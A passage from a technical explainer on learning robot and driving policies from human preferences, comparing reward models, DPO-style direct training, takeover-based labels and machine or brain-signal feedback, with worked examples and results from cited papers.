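| Zhou and Biyik | 60, plus 8 to start | No new steps | 12 sets of recordings | No clear gain from choosing questions | Synthetic |
| Zhou and Biyik | Crowd labels | No new steps | Control tasks | No gain from choosing questions | Human |

The results from human labellers show that a few hundred labels can be enough, especially with good recordings. The researchers tested smaller numbers of labels only with synthetic labellers, so the human results don't show that people can get the same result with a tenth of the labels by using any of these methods.

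Bai and colleagues used 50 human labels per behaviour to teach simulated robots to march in a crouch, prowl, do a backflip and jump high. The 2017 backflip took 900 labels. At 4 to 7 seconds each, 50 labels take 3 to 6 minutes. But the researchers present these behaviours as demonstrations, without scores or a competing method trained on the same labels, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from STAR.

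### On a physical robot

In a simulator, a developer can use fewer labels by running more steps, which take little besides computing time. On a physical robot, steps also take human time, because somebody usually has to watch for accidents and reset the scene. At ten steps a second, supervising 40 to 70 steps takes as long as giving one label, which is 4 to 7 seconds.

This usually means that labels take less of a person's time than environment steps. Giving 1,000 labels takes one to two hours, while supervising a million steps takes 28 hours before counting any resets. Halving the steps would therefore save 14 hours, compared with at most one hour for halving the labels. Another 100 labels are worth collecting if they save more than about 7,000 steps, for instance by stopping the robot from training on a poor reward.

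Methods that reuse recordings are therefore more useful on hardware than in a simulator. A team can label its existing recordings, train a policy on them, and use the robot only to collect behaviour that the recordings lack. Rescoring old steps after each batch of labels is also more valuable on hardware, because replacing those steps would take hours of supervised movement.

The papers give little direct evidence of how well this works. Bai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation and name physical robots as a next step. Zhou and Biyik used recordings from five physical robot arms, but they created the labels by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one. They tested how well the reward models predicted those labels but did not use the models to train a controller.

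Exploration is the hardest part to move to hardware. A reward for unfamiliar situations is harmless in a simulator, but it would encourage a real car to drive onto the verge, onto the pavement and into the oncoming lane. Even 9,000 steps would mean 15 minutes of such driving. It is safer to explore in a simulator and transfer the trained policy, as Merk and colleagues did with their drone, or to restrict exploration to low speeds in a closed area.

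## Training the policy directly on preference labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy until the probabilities it assigns fit the preference labels. Once the labelled recordings exist, this takes no new environment steps, whereas RLHF needs many to train the policy with a learned reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for language models, where a whole reply counts as one decision, so the method needs changes before it suits control.

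### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts with the usual RLHF objective for language models. The policy earns a reward for a good response but pays a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, which is normally a copy of the policy before preference training:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β·ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

x is the situation, y is the response, r is the reward, π is the new policy and π_ref is the reference policy. A larger β increases the penalty for π differing from π_ref.

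The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a car can brake early or late for a junction, the reference policy does each half the time, and the reward for braking early is 1 higher. The best policy then brakes early 73% of the time if β = 1, and 88% of the time if β = 0.5.

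Calculating Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible response, which is too expensive for a language model. The next step is to rearrange the formula so that the reward stands alone:

r(x, y) = β·ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·ln Z(x)

Finally, this expression replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and both responses answer the same x, so the Z(x) terms cancel:

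P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β·ln(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β·ln(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)))))

The DPO loss is −ln of this probability for the response the labeller preferred. In the braking example, the two log-ratios are ln(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and ln(0.27/0.5) = −0.62. They differ by 1, which is the reward gap the example started with. The term β·ln(π/π_ref) therefore works as an implicit reward.

Training on each label raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. As in reward-model training, the update is larger when the current policy ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weighting could make a language model's output degenerate.

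### When the outcome depends on chance

The cancellation works because both responses start from the same prompt, and the formula treats each response as one choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, extend the derivation to a sequence of choices. For each step,

reward = β·ln(π/π_ref) + V(this situation) − V(next situation)

where V is the best return still available, counting the penalty for leaving the reference policy. When the steps are added up, V for every situation in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only V of the starting situation remains, and it cancels if both sequences start in the same place.

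This derivation assumes that each action fully determines the next situation and that both sequences run to the end. Text meets both conditions. In driving, the next situation also depends on other cars, and clips usually start in different situations and stop in the middle of a journey.

With chance involved, the formula has to use the average V over everything that might happen next. The terms then no longer cancel, and each step leaves a remainder:

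luck = V(what happened) − average V(what might have happened)

The DPO formula has no term for luck, so training credits or blames the actions instead.

Suppose a car reaches a queue and can either wait, for a reward of 0, or take a side street. The side street is clear 30% of the time, which is worth 10, and otherwise costs 2. Its average reward is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so it is the better choice. But a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula and judges the outcomes will prefer it only 38% of the time:

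0.3 × 99.995% + 0.7 × 11.9% = 38%

If the reference policy picks each option half the time and β = 1, DPO trains the car to take the side street 38% of the time. The best policy under the same penalty would take it 83% of the time. More labels of this kind would make the 38% more precise without moving it toward 83%.

A reward model can avoid this mistake because it scores the observations in the clip, including the traffic on the side street. With enough labels, it learns to score a clear street 10 and a blocked one −2. The policy then tries the side street many times in the simulator, so its training reflects the average score.

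### Scoring decisions by regret

Contrastive Preference Learning, the method of Hejna and colleagues, assumes that people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues argue. It scores each action by its advantage, which is the negative of its regret. If the objective also gives the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied, the advantage has a simple form:

advantage of an action = α·ln π(action | situation)

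where α sets the size of the bonus and π is the best policy. The software can therefore add up the log-probabilities of the actions in each clip and put the totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. It usually gives later steps slightly less weight.

For example, suppose clip A contains two actions to which the policy gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and clip B two actions with 0.6 and 0.2. With α = 1 and equal weights, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is

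(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 71%

The two clips don't need to start in the same situation, because the method compares each action with the alternatives in that action's own situation. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which each clip is one step long and both clips start in the same situation.

The method accounts for luck correctly only if labellers judge the decision rather than its outcome. Under the regret formula, a labeller who does this and knows how often the side street is clear will prefer taking it 83% of the time, even when it turns out to be blocked. If labellers judge the outcome, the car will still learn to wait in the queue too often.

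Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robot arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison per segment and the simulator's measurements as input, it beat the other methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images, it performed about as well as P-IQL, which fits a reward model and then trains a policy on the recordings. The method took 10.2 hours to train on images, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

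The synthetic labels in these tests came from estimated regret, the quantity the method assumes people use. Results with human labels were less consistent. Contrastive Preference Learning scored 109 to P-IQL's 89 on one set of recordings of a hopping robot, but only 48 to the best rival's 77 on one set for a walking robot. The researchers suspect that the walking robot's labels don't follow regret, because one person made them using rules planned in advance.

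These experiments also needed a learned model of preferences, because each dataset had only 100 or 500 human labels. The researchers trained a network on those labels to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. The network scores whole segments, so it isn't a reward model in the usual sense, but its errors can affect the policy in the same way.

### Recording which policy made each clip

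Old recordings often come from several policies, some much better than others. Suppose a motorway is worth 20 to a skilled driver but only 5 to a novice, who keeps missing the exit, while the side road is worth 10 to both. The motorway is preferred when the skilled driver takes it, but not when the novice does. Software that has no record of who was driving may treat these conflicting labels as chance variation.

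Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, call this problem likelihood mismatch. Contrastive Preference Learning scores an action as if the best policy would take over immediately afterwards. Policy-labeled Preference Learning scores it according to what the policy in the recording would go on to do:

score = α·( ln π(action | situation) − future difference between the recorded policy and π )

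The future difference adds up the KL divergences between two policies over the steps that follow. Each KL divergence measures how differently the policies choose actions. In practice, the software estimates this sum from a limited number of later steps in the same segment. If it uses no later steps, the method becomes Contrastive Preference Learning.

Cho and colleagues used the same six robot arm tasks and the same recordings as Hejna and colleagues, then added recordings from a policy that succeeded only 20% of the time. A program labelled the segments by estimated regret. The table gives the average success rate over the six tasks, calculated from their results, which used four runs per task:

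| Recordings and comparisons | Imitating preferred segments | P-IQL | Contrastive Preference Learning | Policy-labeled Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, every pair compared | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One policy, one comparison per segment | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Two policies, every pair compared | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Two policies, one comparison per segment | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

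The paper describes its method as consistently better than the others. The method has the highest average in every row, but it came first in only 14 of the 24 individual tests, while P-IQL came first in nine. The method never came first on the door-opening task.

Contrastive Preference Learning did worse here than imitating the preferred segments, and with one comparison per segment it lost to P-IQL on all six tasks. This is nearly the opposite of what Hejna and colleagues found. The labels may explain the difference. Cho and colleagues skipped a step that improved the regret estimates, and they warn that their labels may be noisier. If so, direct methods may be more sensitive to label quality than the original tests suggested.

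When the researchers treated the policy behind each segment as unknown, the software used the recorded actions as the ones that the policy would always take. This did little harm when one policy had made the segments, but a lot when two had. In another test, on five tasks, the method learned from new behaviour and performed about as well as PEBBLE, with 8.8% of PEBBLE's parameters and no exploration stage. However, its performance depended heavily on which pairs the program labelled.

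These tests varied the source of the recordings but not how random the tasks were. They support the nearly effortless step of noting which policy produced each clip, but they don't show how well the method would work in unpredictable traffic.

### Good actions can become less likely

All these losses compare the winner with the loser, so training can reduce the loss while making both less likely. Suppose one policy gives the winning action a probability of 0.5 and the losing action 0.1, while a second policy gives them 0.05 and 0.01. The ratio is the same, so both policies fit the label equally well, but the second has a 94% probability of choosing an action that nobody has compared.

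This can happen with a continuous action such as steering. Suppose the policy chooses steering angles from a bell curve centred on 1.5°, with a standard deviation of 1°, and the labeller prefers a clip with an angle of 2° to one with 1°. Moving the centre to 2° raises the predicted chance of this label from 50% to 62% (with β = 1). Moving it to 5°, well past the angle the labeller preferred, raises the chance to 97%. The loss therefore keeps falling, even though the policy is now about 80 times less likely to choose 2° than it was with the original centre.

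Other labels may limit how far the policy changes, for instance a comparison of 2° with 5°. With only a few hundred labels, many such comparisons will be missing. A higher β also limits the change, because the policy then needs to move less to fit each label. *From r to Q* reports that implicit rewards can decline during training, depending on the reference policy. An action whose implicit reward falls becomes less likely relative to the reference policy.

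Hejna and colleagues reduce the problem by multiplying the loser's total by a constant λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the predicted probability of the label is now 61% under the policy that gives the two actions 0.5 and 0.1, but 33% under the policy that gives them 0.05 and 0.01. Training therefore favours the policy that stays close to recorded behaviour. They also tried imitating the recordings before using the labels, which helped in some cases and hurt in others.

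### What direct training saves

Skipping the reinforcement learning stage can save a lot of time on hardware. At ten steps a second, the 3.84 million extra steps that PPO took in Hejna and colleagues' comparison would take about 107 hours. Cai and colleagues' complaint that DPO needs many environment samples is therefore weaker than their complaint about RLHF, although somebody still has to record the behaviour that people compare.

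Labels take as long to give for DPO as for a reward model, and wrong ones still do harm, which is why the correction for flipped labels described earlier was developed for DPO. DPO may even make less use of each label, because a reward model can score any recorded step, whereas 1,000 pairs of 20-step clips give DPO at most 40,000 steps to learn from, or about 67 minutes of driving.

DPO also needs a reference policy that at least occasionally does something close to the wanted behaviour, because the formula for the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities. If the reference policy performs a manoeuvre once in a million attempts, a reward lead of 5 with β = 1 raises this to only about once in 6,700. Rafailov and colleagues usually use a policy already trained on good examples as the reference. If none is available, they train one to imitate the preferred responses. For driving,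 this means having recordings of competent driving before the first comparison.

### When a reward model wins

If both methods had unlimited labels and perfect training, the winner would depend on what their networks can represent. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work through the combinations:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model is too simple |
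|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | Both reach the best policy | DPO does as well or better |
| Policy network is too simple | RLHF does as well or better | Either can win |

RLHF works better than DPO when the policy network is small, because the reward model can still learn people's preferences and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO fits the small network to all the labels, including those about behaviour it can't produce. Collecting new pairs during DPO training doesn't remove this disadvantage. If the reward model is more limited than the policy network, RLHF loses information from the labels that DPO could have used to train the policy directly.

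With limited labels, a simple reward gives RLHF another advantage. Shi and colleagues study a task with two choices in a row, where only k out of d features affect the reward for the first choice. Leaving out constants, the estimation errors with n labels are

reward model ≈ k·ln d / n

DPO ≈ d / n

If 5 of the driving policy's 259 inputs mattered, these formulas would give DPO about nine times the error. A reward model can ignore the irrelevant inputs, but a policy has to account for everything that follows the first choice, and that may depend on all 259. For instance, the value of a steering angle depends on much more than people's preference for smooth driving.

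The factor of nine is optimistic. Achieving it requires searching for the best set of k features, which is slow when there are many features. The faster method has a weaker guarantee, with an error of about √(k·ln d / n). The proof that DPO can't do better than d/n applies only when n is at least about d², or 67,000 labels in this example. With that many labels, the faster method's guarantee is no better than DPO's.

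Shi and colleagues' experiments support the general pattern, but they used a language model with 774 million parameters. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, an explicit reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, and the gap was larger with fewer pairs. The analysis also assumes that each response has a fixed result. Accounting for luck would probably favour a reward model further.

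### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Many recent robot policies are diffusion policies, which start with random numbers and refine them over several rounds into a sequence of actions. The exact probability of an action is difficult to calculate for such a policy, so the diffusion version of DPO uses prediction errors instead. Training adds noise to a recorded action, and the network learns to predict that noise. The new policy's predictions should improve on the reference policy's by more for preferred recordings than for dispreferred ones. Here, too, the loss can fall while predictions for the preferred recordings get worse, as long as predictions for the dispreferred ones get worse faster.

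Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, used this version and three related ones to teach real robot arms different ways of folding trousers, sleeves and T-shirts. They trained each reference policy on 100 demonstrations. For each folding style, they then used 60 demonstrations of that style and 60 of an unwanted one. Twenty of the 60 wanted demonstrations came from people taking over while the policy was running.

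The style of each demonstration determined its label, so nobody had to compare clips. People instead had to give demonstrations, which takes much longer than pressing a key to label a comparison. The unwanted demonstrations may add no work, though, because they can come from existing recordings.

Moletta and colleagues report that the preference methods followed the desired style better, and with fewer demonstrations, than a policy trained only on the desired examples. Their own method, RKO, which needs only a good or bad label for each demonstration, did especially well. It gives more weight to good and bad examples that look alike.

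Similar methods train vision-language-action models on whole attempts. One of them, GRAPE, learns from both successes and failures. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that GRAPE needs pairs of attempts made under the same conditions, which are infeasible to collect in the real world. The DPO derivation assumes the same shared starting point, which in a physical setup would require someone to put every object back in the same place. The paper's method uses human interventions instead of matched pairs.

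*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest numbers from a real robot, though its method doesn't use the DPO loss. The experiment started with PI0.5, a vision-language-action model that failed every attempt to pick up a cube and place it on a plate. The model was first trained on 100 demonstrations. The robot then made a batch of attempts, and a user selected the best 40%. The software trained one branch of the policy on the selected attempts and another on all successful attempts so far. The policy chooses its next actions by amplifying the difference between the two branches. The cycle repeats with new attempts.

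The robot lifted the cube 10.7 cm at first and 19.8 cm after three batches of 50 attempts, but three more batches added only 0.6 cm. In a second test, the time per attempt fell from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds over five batches of 30, which would take between 27 and 50 minutes of robot time, not counting resets. In a third test, the robot learned to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. The success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds. In simulation, pushing the behaviour further from the starting policy reduced success by 20% to 30%.

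These tests show that repeated rounds can produce behaviour that the first policy almost never did, which would be hard to do with a single round of DPO on fixed recordings. However, a program could measure height, speed and throwing distance, so it's unclear how well the method would learn a preference that only a person can judge.

Rho and colleagues also compared their method with DPO on three simulated tasks, with five runs each and the same number of preference labels. They gave DPO new labels in every round and added measures to stabilise it. Their method changed the behaviour most on two tasks. On the third, FDPP, which fits a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning, produced a larger change and a higher success rate than their method. FDPP used about twice as many environment interactions.

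For the driving policy, the developer can compare a reward model with direct training before collecting more data. Both predict a probability for every labelled pair, so the developer can test both on the 100 carefully checked pairs set aside earlier. The developer still needs to test the resulting policies in the simulator. With a fast simulator and unpredictable traffic, the reward model is the safer first choice. Direct training makes more sense for a physical robot that already performs the task and only needs to change its style.

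## Replacing comparisons with interventions or machine judgements

Someone who can drive can watch the policy drive and take the controls when it is about to go wrong, instead of comparing clips. The intervention shows that the policy's action was bad and provides a better one for the same situation. Software can store the two actions as a preference label without asking anyone a question. Two other substitutes still involve judging behaviour. A vision-language model can choose between pictures, and a decoder can look for signs in a person's brain activity that the robot made a mistake.

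### Turning a takeover into labels

Predictive Preference Learning is the method that Cai and colleagues propose for real-time control. In their driving simulator, it works as follows:

1. Once a second, the software forecasts where the car will go over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its current steering and acceleration. The screen shows the forecast as a line of dots in front of the car.
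2. If the dots lead into another car or off the road, the person takes over with a gamepad for the next second. Otherwise the policy keeps driving.
3. At every step of a takeover, the software records the person's action and calculates what the policy would have done. It stores a label that prefers the person's action.
4. The software then forecasts the next L steps as if the car had followed the policy's action, and copies the label to each forecast situation. For driving, L is 4, which is 0.4 seconds.
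5. The policy trains on all the labels and also imitates the person's actions.

People who see a crash coming in the forecast take over early, while the car is still safely in its lane, so their recordings contain few of the dangerous situations that the policy might get into by itself. Copied labels cover some of those situations without anyone driving into them.

Each human-controlled step produces five labels, one for the real situation and four for forecast situations, so a one-second takeover produces 50. A person comparing clips would need more than three minutes to produce 50 labels, at 4 seconds per comparison. But the 50 labels from a takeover are close variations on a single decision, so they contain much less information than 50 separate comparisons.

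Training adds two losses together:

preference loss = −ln [ 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(ln π(a⁺|s) − ln π(a⁻|s)))) ]

imitation loss = −ln π(a⁺|s)

Here s is the situation, a⁺ is the person's action and a⁻ is the policy's. The first loss covers the real and forecast situations, and the second covers only the steps the person controlled. The preference loss is the DPO loss without a reference policy. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a policy that makes a⁺ ten times as likely as a⁻ still gives the label a probability of only 56%. Training therefore keeps widening the gap between the two actions' probabilities for a long time.

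### How far to copy a label

The trained policy can earn less than the person for three reasons. Training may have fitted the labels poorly. The copied labels may be wrong for the situations they were copied to. And the labelled situations may differ from those the policy encounters when it drives alone. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap in expected return is at most of the order of

√(optimisation error + δ_pref) + δ_dist

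The optimisation error is how much worse the policy fits the labels than the person's way of driving would. δ_pref measures how much the stored pairs of actions differ from what the person and the policy would have done in those situations. δ_dist measures the mismatch between the labelled situations and the ones the policy visits.

Changing L moves the last two errors in opposite directions. Suppose the car is drifting towards a barrier and the person steers gently to the left. The same steering would still be right 0.2 seconds later, but after a full second the car would be touching the barrier and the person would brake hard instead. A large L therefore raises δ_pref, because it copies the gentle correction to places where it is no longer enough. A small L raises δ_dist, because it leaves the area near the barrier without labels.

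In the driving simulator, the success rate rose as L went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. The best value of L depends on the task. The researchers used 6 for a robot arm that fits a metal ring over a peg.

The theorem explains this trade-off but can't predict how well a policy will drive. With β at 0.1, the full formula exceeds the largest possible gap in return once δ_pref, which ranges from 0 to 1, passes about 0.07.

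### Twelve minutes of training

Five university students with driving licences and experience of video games tested the method. Each first practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. After training, the policies drove alone on roads they hadn't seen before:

| Method | Training steps | Human-controlled steps | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 10,000 | 2,900 | 76% |
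| Proxy Value Propagation, which also learns from takeovers | 10,000 | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, which asks for help when it is unsure | 10,000 | 3,200 | 45% |
| Imitating recorded human driving | None | 20,000 | 0% |
| The person driving | – | – | 95% |

Cai and colleagues report that the whole experiment with their method took 12 minutes on a desktop computer. The training session they filmed lasted just under 12 minutes but used only about 1,800 human-controlled steps, so a typical session may have been more work than the video suggests. The step counts also leave out most of the attention required, because someone has to watch all 10,000 steps and be ready to take over, although the dots make it easier to see when.

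The method assumes the person always knows the right action and performs it accurately, which the researchers list as a limitation. If the person takes over needlessly for one second, the method stores 50 labels that wrongly count against acceptable driving. All 50 contain the same mistake, so the errors don't cancel out as random label flips would.

The researchers also ran tests with a simulated expert, a network that had trained for 20 million steps and completed 83% of its own drives. These tests show which parts of the method matter. Each version trained for 10,000 steps:

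| Version | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| With the DPO loss and a reference policy | 80% |
| With a simple physics formula for the forecasts | 78% |
| With a random action in place of the expert's | 45% |
| Imitation loss only | 42% |
| With a random action in place of the policy's | 38% |
| Imitating the copied expert actions | 36% |
| Preference loss only | 4% |

The preference loss fails when used alone, probably because it can decrease while both actions become less likely, as in the steering example for DPO. The imitation loss keeps the policy close to the expert's actions.

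Imitating the copied actions worked slightly worse than not copying them at all, probably because an action copied to a forecast situation is only roughly right there. The copied action is usually better than the policy's own action, so it makes a good preference label, but it isn't accurate enough to imitate.

Cai and colleagues say that DPO is hard to apply to real-time control, but the DPO loss did nearly as well as theirs when the labels came from takeovers. It also needed a reference policy, which they trained on 10,000 steps of expert driving. Their objection therefore applies mainly to collecting comparisons rather than to the loss.

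On two robot arm tasks, again with a simulated expert, the method had the highest success rate. It reached 80% on wiping a whiteboard with 200 expert-controlled steps, while the next-best method reached 58% with 2,300. On the ring task, it reached 51%, compared with 35% for the next-best method, but it used about 48,000 expert-controlled steps, roughly as many as that method, so it doesn't save expert effort on every task.

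All the experiments were in simulation, and none compared the method with RLHF or DPO trained on people's comparisons. The time saved is unknown because nobody has trained this policy from comparisons, although twelve minutes is less than the half hour to two hours that the driving developer would set aside for 500 to 1,000 labels. A fair test would give the same people equal time with each method and then compare the policies.

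### Corrections on real robots

*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to vision-language-action models. Its software marks each action as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of actions. The person's corrections and most of the robot's own actions count as good, but the ten steps before each takeover count as bad.

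The training loss builds on KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples. It uses the implicit reward r from DPO, with β set to 1. Training tries to increase

weight / (1 + exp(−(r − z))) for good actions

weight / (1 + exp(−(z − r))) for bad actions

where z measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy overall. Both expressions level off, so training stops pushing an action once its probability has changed a lot. Good actions get more weight when the robot's own choice is far from them, and bad actions get more weight when the robot would still do something similar.

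Marking a fixed number of steps is a crude way to identify bad actions. The researchers recorded their real-robot demonstrations at 20 actions per second, so ten steps cover half a second. If the gripper closes at a bad angle and the person notices two seconds later, all the marked actions come after the mistake. A longer window would include the mistake but also mark many harmless actions as bad, which is also a problem with live ratings.

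On a real robot, Xia and colleagues taught an arm to put a square block with a hole onto a stick. They started with 100 demonstrations and then collected 20 attempts in which a person could take over. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Conditions | Starting policy | Imitating the corrections | Preferences over whole attempts | Action Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setup | 65% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
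| Stick in new places | 25% | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| Different tablecloth | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Different stick colour | 25% | 25% | 45% | 55% |

In the usual setup, the new method succeeded 17 times and the starting policy 13 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The result over all four conditions is more convincing, as the new method succeeded in 45 of 80 trials and the starting policy in 25. The method that compares whole attempts succeeded in 36, so the new method's lead over it is smaller. Even the best policy failed most of the time with a different tablecloth, so the robot would still need someone watching it.

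In simulation, the average success rate rose from 40.5% to 48%. DPO reached only 37%, but the researchers made its bad actions by adding random noise to the robot's predictions, so this result is weak evidence of how DPO would perform when trained on real mistakes.

*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accepts a range of actions around the person's action, instead of treating that action as the only right answer. The more the person and the robot disagree, the wider the range. Suppose the person steers 10° and the robot would have steered 2°. If the range extends half of that difference on either side of the person's action, anything from 6° to 14° is acceptable. The policy then learns from acceptable actions close to what it already tends to do. As it improves, the disagreements shrink and so do the ranges.

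They tested this on a real arm that pushes a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. After 50 demonstrations, neither their method nor plain imitation succeeded once in 40 attempts from difficult starting positions. After they added 40 episodes of human corrections, plain imitation succeeded 23 times and their method 35 times, so the corrections made more difference than the choice of method. People had corrected a policy trained with their method, which may have given that method a small advantage.

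The same researchers found that adding a DPO loss to imitation made it worse in simulation. Average success over four tasks fell from 88% to 69%, with the most harm on the harder tasks, while their own method reached 92%. They suggest that a comparison only shows which of two actions is better and leaves most other actions unconstrained. The DPO loss may have worked for the car in Cai and colleagues' tests because each action was only two numbers. These arms plan a series of movements at once, so there are many more ways to go wrong.

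### Asking a vision-language model

Taking over requires a person who can control the robot. A vision-language model can supply labels with no person present, as long as somebody can describe the goal in words. The most widely copied procedure comes from Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*. The software picks two pictures at random from the robot's recent behaviour and sends them to the model with a description of the goal, such as folding a cloth diagonally. It then asks two questions:

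1. How well does each picture achieve the goal, and how do they compare?
2. Given that analysis, is the first picture better, is the second better, or is there no clear difference?

The software discards pairs with no clear difference and trains an ordinary reward model on the rest. The researchers used the same prompt wording for all seven simulated tasks, changing only the goal. They ask the judging model for a preference instead of a score because scores from such models tend to be noisy and inconsistent, and in their tests preferences led to better policies.

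A model can judge from a single picture whether a cloth is folded, but it needs video or measurements to judge behaviour that unfolds over time, such as whether a car is braking smoothly. *VLP* (2025) trains a model specifically to compare pairs of robot videos according to a written instruction. In a preliminary test, *DAPPER* (2025) asks a general model to compare the tilt and height of a robot's body across videos, and lets it answer that the result is uncertain. That option may not help much, because these models are often overconfident in their choices, as the paper warns.

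Accuracy depends heavily on the task and the model. In their study of patterned errors, Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a family of vision-language models:

| Model size (parameters) | Wrong labels, balancing a pole | Wrong labels, robot arm playing football |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 46% | 46% |
| 32 billion | 7% | 36% |
| 72 billion | 0.8% | 30% |

A large model can easily compare the angle of a pole in two pictures. The football task is harder because it requires judging depth and the goal sometimes hides the ball. The arm did not learn to play from any of the three models' labels. The errors fall mostly on pictures that look alike, so collecting more labels of the same kind may only repeat them. If a 30% error rate were random, about six times as many labels would make up for it, and a machine could easily supply them. Newer models may do better, but a developer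 would have to check this on the task itself.

These error rates measure disagreement with a known reward, which can differ a lot from disagreement with people, as the drone study showed. For the driving policy, a better check is to have a person label 100 of the machine's pairs without seeing its answers, which takes 7 to 12 minutes. If the person disagrees with the machine on 30 of them, the machine isn't ready to label alone.

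### What machine labels save

At the 2017 estimate of $36 for five hours, 1,000 human labels cost about $8. RL-VLM-F asks two questions per pair, so its labels are cheaper only if each question costs less than 0.4 cents. If an engineer paid ten times as much does the labelling, the limit is 4 cents. Pairs that the model can't decide make each usable label more expensive. RL-VLM-F may therefore save little or no money for a single controller.

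The case for machine judgements is stronger for a team that trains many policies, since a person would need about 22 hours to label the 20 runs in the earlier example. A machine can label new clips whenever the software has them, so nobody has to wait.

A team can also divide the labelling between a machine and a person. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) consider large multimodal models too expensive to query repeatedly, so *Preference VLM* uses a simpler model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. It adds up the match scores for all the pictures in a clip and labels the clip with the higher total as the preferred one. It then sorts the labels in the same way as RIME, but instead of leaving out all the doubtful pairs between the two thresholds, it gives a random sample of them to a person to label, up to a fixed budget.

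The person's answers also help adapt the vision-language model to the robot, as does training the model to predict the action that led from one picture to the next. Ghosh and colleagues report that their method matches or beats existing ones on simulated robot arm tasks with up to half as many human labels. For a plan with 1,000 labels, that would save a person about half an hour.

The sorting can miss machine errors because it marks a label as doubtful only when the reward model gives that label a low probability. A pair for which the reward model gives each option a probability near 50% usually passes as clean. With the example settings used for RIME, the filter accepts any label with a probability above about 11%. Machines make most of their mistakes on similar pictures, and many of those pairs will also get probabilities near 50%. The person should therefore label some of these close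 pairs, even when the machine's labels pass the filter.

A different loss can reduce the damage from wrong machine labels. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points to the mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between the label and the predicted probability. If the reward model gives A a 95% chance and the machine wrongly picks B, the usual loss pushes towards B with a strength of 0.95, while the absolute error pushes with only 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. But when the reward model is confident and wrong, a correct label barely changes it either.

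### Reading errors from brain signals

When people see a robot make a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response called the error-related potential. Electrodes in a cap can detect it, so a person can give feedback without pressing anything. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a small network estimates the probability p that a two-second recording contains this response. The robot receives a reward of 1 − p, plus rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

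The network classified recordings from 12 people, mostly with 70% to 90% accuracy. A simulated arm that learned with this feedback picked up a can and placed it correctly in 39% of attempts late in training. With only the ordinary rewards it never succeeded, and with a detailed hand-written reward it succeeded in 54%. The thesis calls the results with brain signals and the hand-written reward comparable, but both varied so much between runs that the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

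The brain signals came from an existing dataset, recorded while people watched a real robot in another experiment, so no one reacted to the simulated arm itself. The results therefore suggest that signals of this quality can guide learning, but not that people would react reliably to this arm for hours. Someone would also have to wear the cap and watch all 150 training episodes, so the method would save little time even though it removes the need to press buttons.

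### Choosing who gives the feedback

The choice depends first on what the available people can do, and then on how safely they can do it:

| Situation | Feedback to try first |
|---|---|
| Someone performs the task well and can take over safely | Interventions |
| People recognise good behaviour but can't produce it | Comparisons of recorded clips |
| Someone could take over, but perhaps not in time | Interventions in a simulator, or comparisons |
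| A picture and a sentence are enough to decide | Machine labels, checked against a person's |

Interventions suit cars and robot arms, which people can steer, but not a simulated body doing a backflip or a drone that receives 50 commands a second during a loop. A policy can also become better at driving than the person who corrects it. Takeovers then teach it to drive worse, although the same person may still be able to tell which of two drives is better.

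On a real road, taking over can be too dangerous even for a good driver. At 108 km/h, a car covers 30 metres during the one-second forecast, and in that time the person has to notice the problem, decide what to do and steer. An emergency stop is safer than a takeover when stopping is harmless, as with a slow robot arm. A stop doesn't show the robot a better action, but software could mark the steps before it as bad, as Action Preference Optimization does with the steps before a takeover. The real-robot tests above always included the person's corrections, so it is unclear how much a robot would learn from stops alone.

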